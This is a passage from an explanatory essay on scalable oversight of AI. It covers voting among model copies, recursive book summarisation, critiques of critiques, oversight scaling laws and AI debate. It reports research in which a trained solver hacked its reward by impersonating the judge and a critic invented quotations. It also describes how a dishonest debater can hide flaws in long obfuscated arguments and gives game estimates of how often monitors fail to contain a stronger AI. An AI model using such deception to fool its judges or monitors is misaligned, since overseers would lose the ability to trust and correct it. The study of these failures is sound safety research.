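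For this reason he proposed a procedure more elaborate than a simple count. Three copies discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each then approves or rejects the three proposals. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If one copy is bad and the other two can't tell, its proposal wins a third of the time and the error rate stays at ε. All the improvement comes from the good copies recognising good proposals more often than chance.

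Longer tasks are harder because each copy may have its own plan. Choosing one copy's first move then commits the group to a plan that the others can't continue if that copy later fails. Christiano argued that the copies must first agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

Voting picks the right answer more often when the wrong answers differ from one another. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) considers a model that gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and no answer 10 per cent of the time. If the wrong answer is always the same, the right answer wins a 16-vote contest only 7.4 per cent of the time. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over 32 alternatives, the right answer wins 88.7 per cent of the time, even though the model is no more accurate.

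Christiano's other requirement was that the copies have similar abilities. A vote among two people and a malicious superintelligence would be unfair, because the superintelligence would have too much influence over the discussion. Even if its own proposal lost, it could steer the vote towards whichever of the other two had a flaw that people would miss. Copies of one model meet this requirement, but they are especially likely to share errors. Mixing strong and weak models makes shared errors less likely, but the models no longer have similar abilities.

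### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how well voting can work in good conditions. The researchers' system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. For every move, the researchers gave fresh copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, the current position and a strategy to follow. They accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every alternative.

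If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree, the wrong move wins with probability:

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

When one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move. A chain of a million moves would then succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time, and the system did finish without a mistake. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

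Errors still coincided more often than they would have if every move had been equally hard. In that case, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but the number was much higher until the researchers discarded very long and badly formatted answers, which tended to come from confused reasoning. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

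The puzzle also has exactly one right move at each step, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Someone judging a plan has neither advantage. The model stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when each level trains the next.

### Reliability at the cost of capability

Copies that spend their time discussing and voting have less time for the work itself. Suppose a round of combining parts adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its error rate by R′, while a round of voting takes away Δ and divides the error rate by R. Christiano's condition for making progress without losing reliability is:

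Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If combining parts multiplies errors by ten and voting divides them by three, the system needs about 2.1 rounds of voting to offset the errors from each round of combining. The system therefore gains capability overall only if each round of combining adds more than 2.1 times as much capability as a round of voting takes away. Christiano thought such a balance quite plausible but far from certain. He also noted that the reliability of the people and of the training method limits how low the error rate can go.

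The R in this condition is a fixed factor, which Christiano expected to be more realistic than the squaring in the simple vote. Squaring requires the good copies to reach the right consensus every time. With squaring, a low enough starting error rate guarantees improvement. With a fixed factor, the starting rate doesn't matter, and errors shrink only if the factor outweighs the growth from combining parts.

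Checking answers one at a time also reduces errors by a fixed factor. Let β be the share of right answers that a checker accepts and α the share of wrong ones. Aksu shows that acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by:

Λ = β / α

A checker that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones has a Λ of 9. It reduces an error rate of 1 per cent to about 0.11 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten such parts is wrong is about 1.1 per cent, so errors grow slightly. If the checker accepted only 5 per cent of wrong answers, that chance would fall to about 0.56 per cent and errors would shrink. As a rule, when error rates are small, Λ must be larger than the number of parts for errors to shrink.

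We can multiply the factors for several checkers together only if their mistakes are independent of one another and of the system they check. Λ can fall during training. In the earlier example of training for approval, it ends slightly below one, so the judge's approval is no longer evidence that an answer is right.

Missing answers are easier to handle than wrong ones. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts the theory of error-correcting codes to agents that check one another's work, and also derives a threshold for reliable operation. In its model, an agent or checker may fail to answer, or its message may get lost, but any answer that arrives is correct. Other checks can often supply the missing answer. The theory doesn't cover confidently wrong answers or shared failures, which are the main danger for a chain of judges.

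Training can also remove some errors between levels. Christiano observed that if an overseer fails at random 1 per cent of the time, the average reward changes by only about 0.01, so a model trained by reinforcement learning should still avoid very bad actions. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports a small test of a related idea. The model answered smaller questions for an overseer, who combined those answers into a full answer, and the model was then trained on the full answers. When the researcher deliberately introduced failures into the overseer, the model learned to be more reliable than the overseer, though the researcher wrote that the experiments gave few insights.

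This agrees with what Burns and colleagues found about random label errors. But training, like voting, works by averaging, so both are likely to leave the same systematic errors uncorrected.

### Oversight as a contest

None of these formulas includes a measured rate at which a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated such rates by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They scored both sides with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability:

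1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side an even chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

The researchers had language models play four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden enemy among its members. In Debate, a judge hears two sides and picks the true answer. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden malicious change to a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI system at a fictional company. The researchers rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, then compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

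In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not noticeably better opponents. In Mafia, they were better in both roles, but performance as overseer improved faster with capability. In Backdoor Code, performance as opponent improved more, because more capable models more often produced a change that worked, not because their changes were harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which became the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. In the simplest case, skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Let D be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and A the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. With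 n equal steps:

chance of success = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail. With a gap of 800 points and an overseer advantage of 400, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time, two steps 25 per cent, four steps 33 per cent and eight steps 27 per cent, so four is the best choice. Small steps help only if the game favours the overseer. Without that advantage, one step is best, because even a tiny step succeeds only about half the time, and a long series of such steps will almost certainly include a failure.

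The researchers estimated the chance of success across a general gap of 400 points, using their measured ratings and the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates generally fall as the gap widens. A developer would probably need to repeat the whole chain for later systems. Even if each chain had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would drop below half after 14 chains.

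All these estimates assume that the steps are independent, but the researchers measured only single steps. They acknowledge that in real oversight one step may depend on another, which could make errors either compound or fade. In the four-step example, each step succeeds about 76 per cent of the time, so the chance that all four succeed is 33 per cent if the steps are independent. Without that assumption, Aksu's limits put the chance anywhere from 4 to 76 per cent, depending on how the failures overlap.

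The 400-point gap is also wider than the 274-point range of the models in the study, so the estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The opponents followed prompts and had not been trained to defeat oversight. The calculation assumes that a system that passes one round of oversight can be trusted to carry out the next, which the games did not test.

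## Experiments with summaries of summaries and critiques of critiques

Engels and colleagues multiplied the results of single steps instead of running the steps as a chain. Only a few researchers have run several levels, and most reported the quality of the final output, not how the error rate changed from one level to the next.

### Summarising a novel in stages

Leike and colleagues gave a novel as one example of work too long to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used GPT-3 to summarise whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their labelers needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single step of the method described below.

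A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words, and the model summarised each passage in up to about 100 words. The model then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and summarised the results again until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took three rounds of combining. The same model wrote every summary, and it also saw earlier summaries from the same level so it could follow the story.

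People trained the model by writing example summaries and comparing pairs of summaries it had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just read, which at the upper levels was a set of its earlier summaries. This made the work quick, but it hid any mistake made at a lower level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". If the summary one level up had repeated this, a labeler following the instructions would have had to call it accurate.

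Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 per cent, but on average its summaries were much worse than human-written ones. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any single step. Wu and colleagues explain that mistakes at lower levels "compound at each composition task" and lead to large errors at the top.

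This is probably right, but the drop in ratings doesn't measure how fast errors grow. The people who rated the whole-book summaries had read the books, so they could also see mistakes from the first level that the step-by-step labelers had no way to notice. The researchers reported ratings, not error rates, so nobody can calculate an error ratio from their results.

Many of the faults were omissions. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The researchers also tried to answer 100 questions about books and film scripts from the top-level summaries alone. They judged that the ordinary summaries gave a correct answer to 10. When they included the question at every summarization step, the number rose to 29. The model could therefore have kept much of the missing information, but dropped it along the way because nothing marked it as important.

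Some mistakes came from the model's earlier training rather than from the lower-level summaries. When it summarized a *Hunger Games* prequel, for example, it added characters from the original trilogy.

The finding most relevant to assisted evaluation is that labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor work at one level made human judgement less reliable at the next. Extra training on the original passages also generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. However, training on every level did no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers suspected noisy comparisons at the upper levels, among other causes, but could not rule out a bug.

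One suggested fix is to let labelers consult the original text when the summaries look confused or contradictory. That would have helped with contradictions, but "her hand in marriage" looks sensible, so it would have given labelers no reason to check.

### Trees of small judgements

*What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which Ought, a non-profit research organisation, put people in every role. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, never the whole review. Two experts who had read the review proposed answers, one honestly and one to deceive. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question also got one honest and one deceptive answer, and another judge had to choose between them by the same procedure.

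Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree of questions still had no answer after more than two months, though 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, so Ought began looking into giving each question to several people and taking a vote.

Ought (2020) then tried much smaller trees. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and backed those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

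| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The extra level made a difference of one or two claims, and Ought says the results don't show whether it helped. The researchers also chose the passing marks afterwards, separately for each row, to keep false acceptances rare. With another setting, judges using the larger trees accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

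Requiring every step to pass makes it easier to catch false claims but also to reject true ones, as with the proofs that had to pass eight checks. This fits the low acceptance of true claims shown in the table.

Eight of the nine false acceptances involved missing evidence. For example, one claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. None established that he was glad because of the politics, and in fact he was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing.

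Ought told the judges of the main claim to assume that the smaller claims were true, so a mistaken judgement about a smaller claim could not mislead them. Only the final rule combined the two judgements. This separation makes it easy to see which step failed, but it also means the experiment could not show an error passing from one judge to another. Wei Dai, commenting on Owain_Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), found the results not very conclusive and could not find any later ones.

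### Training a model on its own combined answers

Wu and colleagues' method is close to iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers that an overseer assembles with the model's help. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested iterated amplification on five computing puzzles, with a short program in place of the human overseer.

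In one puzzle, each of 64 items points to another, and the question is where you end up after following the pointers a given number of times. To find the answer for 32 steps, the program asks the model where 16 steps lead, then where another 16 lead from there. The model never receives the correct answers for long chains of steps. Instead, it trains on the combined answers until it can answer 32-step questions directly, and the program can then use it for longer chains.

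A combined answer is normally right only if all its parts are, and Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall with each added level during training. Combined answers at one level were slightly less accurate than the model's direct answers at the level below, and the model, which was learning to imitate those combined answers, was less accurate still. The error ratio was therefore above one while the model was learning, although the researchers plotted accuracy and did not calculate a ratio.

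The method still solved all five puzzles almost as quickly as training on the right answers did. Errors grew from level to level, but further training kept reducing them at each level, so fewer were passed on. The puzzles were also easier for the method than tasks that rely on human judgement, because the program never split a question badly and always got the right answer when it looked up a basic fact, such as where one item points. On some puzzles it could also check the model's replies. When it asked for the first stop on the shortest route between two points, it tested whether that stop was next to the start, and returned a question mark if not. The researchers caution that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

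Newer models can learn to split their own reasoning into subtasks. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that mistakes in subtasks may spread as the levels multiply. One protection it points out is that the model passes up only the result of each finished subtask and discards the working, so a slip in the working can't confuse other parts of the task. But if the result is wrong, the level above no longer has the working that might have exposed the error. In the tree of book summaries, by contrast, a person could trace a doubtful statement back to the passage it came from.

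### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of several levels of judging. The hypothesis was that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still, much as a manager can assess a subordinate's report without redoing the work.

At the first level, a person reads a multiple-choice question and two attempts to answer it, then writes a critique and chooses an answer. At the second level, a person reads all of that plus two first-level critiques, and at the third, two second-level critiques as well. Because everyone sees the original question, a judge who distrusts the earlier answers and critiques can ignore them and solve the problem directly. The people judging summaries of summaries could not do this.

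Wen and colleagues began with people in every role, recruiting 32 graduates and using five sets of 64 exam questions. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent for first attempts to 82.5 for critiques, 90.6 for second-level critiques and 93.8 for third-level ones. Each level had between a half and two thirds as many errors as the level below. On an English exam that few participants had passed, accuracy rose from 49.1 to 67.2 per cent over the same levels, and each level had between 82 and 93 per cent as many errors as the level below. The paper reports only the accuracies, and the error comparisons are calculated from them.

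They then used two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on harder mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the participants did. The models wrote the attempts and every critique except the last, which a person wrote.

| Model and subject | Person alone | AI answers | Human critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, mathematics | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
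| Larger model, mathematics | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Smaller model, English | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Larger model, English | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who could see the model's work did better than its first answers in almost every case. They also did better than the model's own critique at the same level in six of eight comparisons. But the evidence that more levels help is weak. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions and one human verdict on each, so the rise from 53.1 to 56.3 per cent amounts to two questions. In three of the four rows, accuracy fell at the third level.

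The last judge did not clearly work faster, either. When judging the smaller model's mathematics, people took about 23 minutes per question both alone and with two attempts, 24 at the second level and 17 at the third. Their average confidence rose from 2.2 out of five to 3.2 at the second level. On the English questions, confidence in judging the smaller model's work rose slightly at the third level, while accuracy fell by three points.

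### How much comes from seeing more attempts

A third-level critique builds on six earlier pieces of work, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts to compare. On the English exam where people filled every role, the seven pieces together took nearly two hours per question, though the last judge spent only 14 minutes.

Wen and colleagues checked this by comparing each level with a vote that used about the same amount of work. In school mathematics, a vote among seven separate first attempts was right 85.9 per cent of the time. Voting therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the total improvement from 66.3 to 93.8 per cent, without anyone reading anyone else's reasoning. On the English exam, it accounts for less than half of the improvement.

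Across the five subjects, second-level critiques were on average 4.6 points more accurate than single critiques, but only 1.6 points (one question in 64) more accurate than a vote among three critiques. In Chinese reading, there was no difference between second-level critiques and the vote.

Second- and third-level judges did much better than another baseline, a count of all the answers in front of them. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges added new insight, but it doesn't show much because the baseline is weak. The count gave first attempts as much weight as the critiques written to improve on them, and in all five subjects it was less accurate than copying one of the latest critiques.

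The experiments in which people judged AI work had no voting baseline, but the formula for people who answer what they know and copy the rest gives a rough idea of what to expect. With four options, a score of 43.8 per cent suggests that people knew a quarter of the mathematics answers. If they had copied the smaller model's first attempt on the others, they would have scored about 60 per cent, more than they did at any level. Copying the larger model's would have given 72 per cent, also higher than every result in its row. Even if these estimates are too high, the participants could have beaten the model by this much without judging its arguments.

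The choice of questions also favoured the method. The researchers removed every question that the model had always answered correctly or always wrongly. This excluded the mistakes a model makes on every attempt, which are the hardest for a second opinion from the same model to correct.

### When both earlier judgements are wrong

Wen and colleagues also had language models fill every role. For most models and subjects, critiques at any level brought little or no improvement over the first answers. The strongest evidence for extra levels came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. Its accuracy rose from 31.7 per cent to 34.6, 35.2 and 35.9 per cent with successive levels of critique. With Google's Gemma 2, on questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 24.7 to 40.0 per cent at the first level and then fell to 34.7 per cent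 at the second. The researchers had selected these questions because the first answers were often wrong, so chance alone could account for some of the improvement.

They also came close to tracing errors from one level to the next, by sorting the verdicts according to whether the two judgements just below were right. These are the results for the Qwen model:

| The two judgements below | Critique right | Second level right | Third level right |
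|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The model almost always agreed with two judgements that were both right or both wrong, and did little better than chance when they differed. Gemma 2 recovered from two wrong answers 13.6 per cent of the time at the first level, but from two wrong critiques only 4.8 per cent of the time, and only 2.7 per cent at the third level. These rates are low partly because two wrong answers are a sign of a hard question. But they also suggest that once both inputs contain an error, another level of the same model will almost never remove it.

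The table also shows why the chain gained so little. Suppose half of the Qwen model's answers are right and its mistakes are independent. A quarter of the pairs are then both right, half are mixed and a quarter are both wrong, so the critic is right on:

0.25 × 98.4 + 0.5 × 55.5 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 52.6 per cent

This is an error ratio of about 0.95. The next level would probably gain even less, because its two critics have read the same pair of answers and should disagree less often. This model has almost no chance to improve unless the critics disagree.

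Wen and colleagues didn't publish such a table for the human judges, so their results don't show the chain's correction rate, which is how often a person got a question right after both of the model's critiques were wrong.

### Levels that train one another

Nobody trained a model on the verdicts in the critique experiments, but DeepSeek did train one on verdicts from its proof critic and the second checker that reviewed the critic's reports. Shao and colleagues also found that checking a reported flaw was easier than finding one, and that models needed less data to learn to check. This supports the hypothesis behind critiques of critiques, at least in subjects where a flaw is usually a definite step that someone can inspect.

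In each round, the improved critic became the starting point for the model that writes proofs. The next round's critic started from a model that combined both skills. The proof writer and its critic are therefore closely related and may miss the same errors. As one safeguard, the automatic labelling did not have to reach a verdict. If too few of the harshest analyses passed the second check, the system discarded the proof or sent it to an expert.

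Shao and colleagues measured how much repeated revision improved the proofs by scoring them with a vote among 32 analyses from their own critic, so a flaw that the critic consistently missed would not have lowered the scores. The experts' marks for the final proofs are an independent measure of the finished system. However, the researchers did not report how often the labels were wrong in each round, so the error ratio between rounds is unknown.

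## Debate and the problem of flaws hidden in long arguments

In the experiments with critiques of critiques, each judge had to read everything the earlier judges had written. In a debate, an opponent picks out the part of an argument that the judge should check, and wins by picking a part that is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on this zero-sum game. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so honest answers will win more often and training will favour them.

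### One disputed claim at a time

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. A reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. A judge can quickly look up which version is in use without understanding the rest of the change.

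If every claim splits into ten smaller ones, over six levels, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom. The debaters follow one path down, so the judge settles only one of them. A reviewer who combines ten parts at each level can pick up an error from any of them, whereas the verdict in a debate depends on a single judgement, provided the honest side always disputes a false claim. Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal play, a judge with little time can reach the right answer to problems far too complex for the judge to check alone. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never fail to find the false claim.

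### Hidden stories and visible problems

The early experiments used questions about the QuALITY short stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters were people who had access to the story, and the judges could read only the passages the debaters chose to quote. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after consultancy in which experts defended assigned answers. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the mistakes in consultancy came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can counter that by quoting the missing passage.

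In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help, and AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent. More persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate, because greater skill helped the side with the right answer more.

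In both successes, the judge lacked information that a quotation could supply. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Someone reviewing the hospital plan already has all forty pages but lacks the ability to tell whether the plan would work.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested judges of this kind in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also from 2024. On mathematics, coding and logic problems, the judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem but was worse at solving it than the debaters. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and it did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

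Assigning the consultant an answer to defend can also make debate look better than it is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an AI judge that accepted the consultant's answer about 90 per cent of the time, which made consultancy an easy baseline to beat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used a better-calibrated judge and still found an advantage for debate, but that judge could not read the story either.

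Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems, because their judges could see the whole task and the baseline was open consultancy. Debate helped in three of their five model pairings, the ones where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say, but the pattern fits the earlier results. For debate to help, a debater has to have something the judge lacks, such as access to a hidden passage or more skill at spotting mistakes, and the judge has to be able to check what the debater points out.

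Other evidence on judges who lack ability is weak. Recchia and colleagues found no clear overall gain when people read an argument for each answer, and Engels and colleagues' estimate for debate was barely above what a judge would achieve by guessing.

### Human and AI judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed, so the researchers could see whether debate corrected them.

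People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. The debate percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right beforehand and 53 afterwards. The improvement is probably real, but 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

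Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when several people read the same debate and the researchers weighted their votes by confidence. In a larger pool of participants, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence after the debate at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore keep the confident verdicts and judge the other items another way, though a very high confidence threshold would exclude most of the labels.

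The results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. These results matter because the judge used during training is usually an AI.

Even human judges respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, include a logical fallacy or exploit first impressions. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one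 AI judge, so the tricks in ordinary debates may be less effective. But training a debater to win would similarly select for tricks that work.

### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can stop a model from learning to exploit its judge. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which was rewarded for the votes the solution didn't win.

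Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that and the peak without a critic. Avoiding the decline is more useful than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked.

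This happened even though the critic did not become honest. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. In another test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. It learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately, so getting a weaker judge to accept the truth is evidently a different skill from knowing it.

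Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which Wells and colleagues saw solutions improve even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The solver can apparently keep learning from a judge that has become too harsh, which fits the finding that false acceptances usually harm training more than false rejections do.

An experiment by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, raises doubts about whether the critic needs training. The group imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming questions, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no clear difference. However, the main test covered only 28 questions, and in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, an untrained critic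 did no better than no critic.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

All these tests used fairly short exchanges. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had three turns of up to 100 words each, which leaves little room for a long argument with a mistake buried in it.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes people debating physics problems in a more elaborate format. Dishonest debaters tried several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the system when it made the statement, so that its opponent could question the copy later. But the researchers found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

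Suppose an argument has 100 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because they reached the right answer another way, but neither knows which step is false. If the honest debater guesses which step to dispute, it will choose a sound one 99 times out of 100 and lose. It could instead say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

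If the judge checked ten of the 100 steps at random, they would find the false step only 10 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it would take 95 checks. Suppose instead that the argument has enough supporting evidence that its conclusion fails only if at least 20 steps are false. If the conclusion is wrong, ten random checks will then find a false step about 90 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or if many of its steps must be wrong before it fails.

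A dishonest debater can build an argument with a hidden flaw without knowing where the flaw is. It chooses an intermediate claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim supports its answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it either is defending something true or has several false claims it can treat as established.

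Factoring large numbers shows how a dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw the honest debater can't locate. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors other than 1 and itself, but no known method can find them quickly in the hardest cases. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, which is too hard. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain why nobody should expect to find the mistake.

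Their physics debates offered no such explanation, and honest arguments there were long too. Two had about 30 claims each with less than half the argument written out, and the largest disagreement on a claim at the bottom of the argument was between about 100 and 96 per cent confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

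One way to address this problem is to write down the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. The opponent then points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this protects the honest side without requiring much more work than solving the original problem. But a model may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned from vast data, and the version of the argument that people can follow may be too long to write. Anthropic (2023) described another format, in which the judge weighs the entire debate instead of a single disputed claim. It expected this format to be less brittle, but also expected that some questions would require enormous resources to settle and others would perhaps be impossible to settle.

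### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier job. It no longer has to find the false step, only to estimate how likely each step is to be true. They call the side that makes the argument the prover, or Alice, and the other side the estimator, or Bob. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim under debate is true.
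2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which smaller claims count as true, and a fixed rule works out whether the larger claim then holds.
5. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
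6. Alice chooses one smaller claim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for that claim. In the last round, a person judges it directly.

Let p be Bob's probability for the current claim. Let v be 1 if the claim holds, either in the draw or, in the last round, in the person's judgement, and 0 if it doesn't. Let s be +1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. If k rounds remain after this one, then:

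Alice's reward = (1/ρ)^k · s · (v − p)

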